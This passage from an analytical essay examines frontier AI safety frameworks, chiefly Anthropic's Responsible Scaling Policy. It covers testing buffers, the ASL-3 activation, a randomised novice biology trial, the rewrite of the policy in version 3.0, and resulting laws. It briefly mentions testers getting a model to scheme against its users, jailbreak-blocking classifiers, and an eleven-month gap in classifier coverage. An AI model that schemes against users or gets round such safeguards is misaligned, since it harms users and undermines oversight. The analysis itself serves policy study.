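Security is also one of the slowest protections to build. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky wrote that it was probably impossible to make model weights impenetrable to foreign intelligence services, though making theft harder seemed possible and useful. By February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The company's policy implied that such models would need protection from state-backed theft. Karnofsky, who was by then at Anthropic, saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without either pausing development, potentially for years, or focusing on security to such an extreme that the effect would be similar.

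By the earlier arithmetic, a buffer that gives two years' notice in every case must equal the testing interval multiplied by the error factor e and by the growth in effective compute during the building time. With tests at every fourfold increase, no error and the same illustrative tenfold annual growth, this is 4 × 1 × 100, or 400. The tests would have to trigger at one four-hundredth of the dangerous level, and testers would struggle to find a precursor that usefully predicts the danger from so far below it.

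A buffer of practical size is therefore too small to give a company time to build the hardest protections. Anthropic's 2023 buffer had the narrower purpose of making sure a pause began early enough. If the scheme worked, the company would train a model that just passed the test but was still slightly below the level of concern, then pause until it had built the protections. A company unwilling to pause gets much less from the same buffer, perhaps a few months to finish protections it has mostly built already.

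The alternative is to start building mitigations long before any test triggers. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers prepare them based on forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold. This could give years of notice instead of months, but forecasts of this kind have often been wrong. The approach also loses some of the appeal that if-then commitments have for sceptics.

### Buffers in later frameworks

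Since 2023, few companies have made commitments as specific as Anthropic's two numbers. Barnett and Thiergart note that even the next version of Anthropic's policy relied on a buffer only implicitly.

Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, if a model reached the trigger before the protections were ready, the company would pause development or deployment or take other measures, such as more precise early-warning tests. Later versions use an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company may adjust this threshold, or test more often, if the pace of progress makes the buffer inadequate.

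There is a good case for this flexibility. A fixed buffer gives less time as progress speeds up, and the formula from Bova and colleagues implies that better tests justify a smaller one. But a company with a valuable model close to the trigger has an incentive to decide that its tests have become precise enough to continue. Without a published buffer, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company adjusted it for sound reasons or for convenience.

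An outside review first posted in December 2025 gave most companies low marks on this part of their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company commits to repeating its tests at set intervals of both time and growth in effective compute. Anthropic scored 100 percent for its May 2025 policy. The South Korean company Naver scored 90 percent for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10 percent or less, including Google DeepMind, which scored 10 percent. OpenAI, which had planned in 2023 to test at every doubling of effective compute, scored zero.

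The companies scored lower on accounting for improvements made after training, which could use up a buffer without any new training run. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each company explained how its tests allow for such gains, or justified the size of a safety margin. The highest score was 50 percent, which Anthropic and Microsoft both received. Microsoft got it for promising to repeat its tests at least every six months to catch such gains.

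The reviewers graded the companies' written promises, not their practices or whether the promised measures are adequate. Anthropic got full marks for test frequency because it stated an interval, whether or not that interval was short enough. A company with a low score may still have good practices. But outsiders can work out the worst case only if they know the testing interval, the buffer and the dangerous level, and most frameworks leave at least one of these vague. Google DeepMind's framework became vaguer between its second and third versions. The second defined one threshold for AI research as accelerating progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, while the third refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

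## What happened when the warnings came

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3, the protections its policy required for models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. It had not shown that Opus 4 could give such help, but the model did well enough in tests that the company could "no longer confidently rule out" the danger.

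Anthropic had changed its rules so that doubt about a model's capabilities was enough to trigger stronger safeguards. Under its 2023 policy, tests chosen in advance decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. From October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Karnofsky had proposed a similar default to caution for models that pass a limit eval, the hardest practical test. Anthropic applied its new rule to Opus 4 before anyone had completed a large hands-on trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work.

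Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that multiple companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These companies treated an ambiguous result as a warning and added protections, which is much of what Karnofsky proposes. But they could still release their models, so their actions don't show whether a company would hold one back.

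Anthropic's main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content. The company found that it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost.

The security half of ASL-3 is harder to judge because Anthropic narrowed it in the month it took effect. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that novices were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak that anyone could use than through theft by one of a few employees. That is plausible, but a company running late could also lower a standard in order to meet it. Karnofsky later wrote that people had disagreed about what the standard required. He thought stopping technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights had been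 unrealistic in the time available.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In February 2026 Karnofsky mentioned a well-resourced randomised trial of the weapons risk whose results were still to come. He did not name it, but it was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had reported six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial, which resembles the safe experiment with harmless stand-ins that Karnofsky described in 2024.

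The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A control group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, the model that had triggered ASL-3. Participants received goals but had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

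The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five in the control group (6.6 percent).

This is some evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of Karnofsky's tripwire, a success rate above roughly 10 percent. The participants had less than the six months he allowed, but their job was easier because they did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form.

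The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling.

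The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, 40 percent of the group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who are better at using AI might gain more from the same models.

Computer-based tests gave more worrying results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The laboratory trial suggests that such gains do not carry over fully to practical work, so a policy based on computer tests alone would probably have overstated the danger from novices in 2025.

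The trial was also out of date when its results appeared. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), counted four new frontier models launched while it ran. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, whereas companies typically plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. He proposed running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests. In the meantime, companies would release models and tighten the safeguards if a trial found a problem. They can do this only if they still control access to the model. He also advised them to build safeguards before any trial shows a need, since the classifiers had probably taken months to develop.

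### The grey zone

More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still could not make a good case that the risk was low or a compelling case that it was high. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone and expects developers to spend a long time in it.

Karnofsky now thinks that the early writing on these policies, including the escape clause he had quoted from METR, overstated how well evaluations would inform the world about risk and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. He called it a mistake to have imagined a single line that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

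The two requirements conflict because a developer that leaves a buffer has to act before anyone can demonstrate the danger, and a more cautious trigger means acting on weaker evidence. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act as well, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case".

Ambiguous evidence also weakens the escape clause. METR's version required a developer to announce that its scaling was no longer safe, which it cannot do convincingly without clear evidence. Karnofsky expected that invoking the clause in the political climate of early 2026 would alarm nobody and would show other companies that they could drop their commitments when these became inconvenient. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would make the company look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

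Karnofsky also worried about how the old policy affected Anthropic's judgement. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown, because the necessary security was years away. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the capabilities, or that protections were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he works there and has a financial interest in the company, and outsiders could not easily check. His admission is still useful evidence because it goes against the company's interest. It also points to a weakness in any if-then commitment that leaves the developer to interpret its own tests, because the temptation to avoid a positive result grows with the harm that result would do to the developer.

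Karnofsky counts resistance to jailbreaks as a partial success. Anthropic's researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required strong resistance, and keeping them running took cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He believes the company would not have achieved this without something like the RSP, though he is unsure that it was the best use of the effort. Results on security were more mixed, since the focus on protecting model weights may have drawn attention away from more ordinary weaknesses. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

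The classifiers also had a large gap in their coverage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The gap shows that a company can activate the required protection and still leave part of its own system uncovered for eleven months, though it does not show that anyone got help with a weapon.

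### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced most of the old structure in version 3.0 of its policy, released on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work. The summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Version 3.0 drops that language and the implied promise to pause.

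Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It now treats security strong enough to resist theft by states as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

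Anthropic now starts from looser commitments and tightens them in certain conditions. Under the first two versions of its policy, it started from strict commitments and could relax them if competitors did not keep up. Williams and Freund explain in their analysis for GovAI that the escape clause in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

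Two of these conditions can still require a delay, and both apply only to models that cross a very high threshold for automating AI research. Under the first, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are as good. Neither condition would apply in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds.

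Two kinds of public document partly replace the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security and other protections, which Anthropic describes as public targets and not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must explain why and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

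Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 states explicitly that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request an outside review of a Risk Report. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees must receive each report in full.

### How Anthropic judges thresholds now

The thresholds have become harder to apply. Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was once the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, when that threshold still applied, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

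Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a more distant one, and Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

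Under the second route, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI did much of the research but progress from other sources slowed, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Its reason is that the trend might simply continue. The definition is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and Anthropic concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". Measuring overall speed also gives a late warning, because the acceleration must already be visible or expected.

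In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the danger as low or very low in all four of its categories, with substantial uncertainty about novel chemical and biological weapons. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research with access to some non-public material. It had significant concerns about the rigour of the argument and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Expert judgement remains central to the weapons assessments. When Anthropic later concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to design a novel weapon, it relied heavily on a small number of human experts.

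The reports have nevertheless revealed things that outsiders would not otherwise have known. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic disclosed the gap in the classifiers, raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, and described an internal model that it did not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because the company was disclosing alarming information that it did not have to.

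### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics of version 3.0 argue that the if-then structure, which required Anthropic to pause if protections were late, was the whole point of the policy. Some say Anthropic employees had repeatedly described it to them as binding, and that people had chosen careers on that understanding. In their view, a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the condition when it is close to being met.

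Karnofsky answers that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. His earlier writing relied on commitments leading to regulation and discussed escape clauses. He had always expected a first version to change a great deal. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, though he says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

Karnofsky's defence is stronger for his own paper than for Anthropic's policy. The 2024 paper supports what he says about regulation and escape clauses, but its definition of an if-then commitment included delay and made no exception for competition. Anthropic put its promise in the first lines of its policy and the escape clause in a footnote, so a reader could reasonably take the promise at face value.

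Williams and Freund at first disliked the removal of the pause commitment because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave a promise in place that it would not follow. They also valued the new reports, though these still rely largely on Anthropic assessing itself. They still worry, among other things, that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open. They also think that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be doing more to obtain regulation.

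### When warnings have no consequences

The policy analyst Anton Leicht had warned of a related problem in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new. He argues that companies which publish alarming test results and then release the model anyway teach everyone to ignore them. If the results show serious danger, the release is a scandal. If they only show where the technology is heading, the alarm is exaggerated, and sceptics will later cite the harmless release as a reason to dismiss a real warning. He suggests that someone should turn each set of results into a clear recommendation, from unrestricted release to no release.

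He also doubts that evaluations can support regulation while people interpret the same result in opposite ways. If testers get a model to scheme against its users, worried people see a dangerous ability, while sceptics point out that the testers set up the situation. The two sides would then struggle to agree on a legal threshold.

ASL-3 is a partial counterexample because a worrying result led Anthropic to adopt costly protections, though it still released the model. Version 3.0 makes Leicht's concern more pressing. Anthropic can now report that risk across the industry is high and still proceed, as long as it explains its decision. If comparison with competitors plays a major part in that decision, its board and the Trust must also approve. Whether such a report leads to action depends on people outside the company.

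### The laws that followed

In 2024 Karnofsky thought regulation might follow in as little as two years, and the first laws took about that long. By February 2026, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act had begun to require leading developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. According to GovAI, SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on these risks.

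The content is much weaker than he had hoped. By his account, no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under defined circumstances. He has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, and that it is much easier to require what companies already do. The most burdensome protections therefore have no obvious way to become law. Companies say they cannot adopt such protections alone because competitors would overtake them, and legislators are reluctant to require what no company has adopted.

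Karnofsky now hopes for a more gradual process, in which companies adopt more measures that reduce risk without slowing them down, and laws then make those measures compulsory. Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal for regulation in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.
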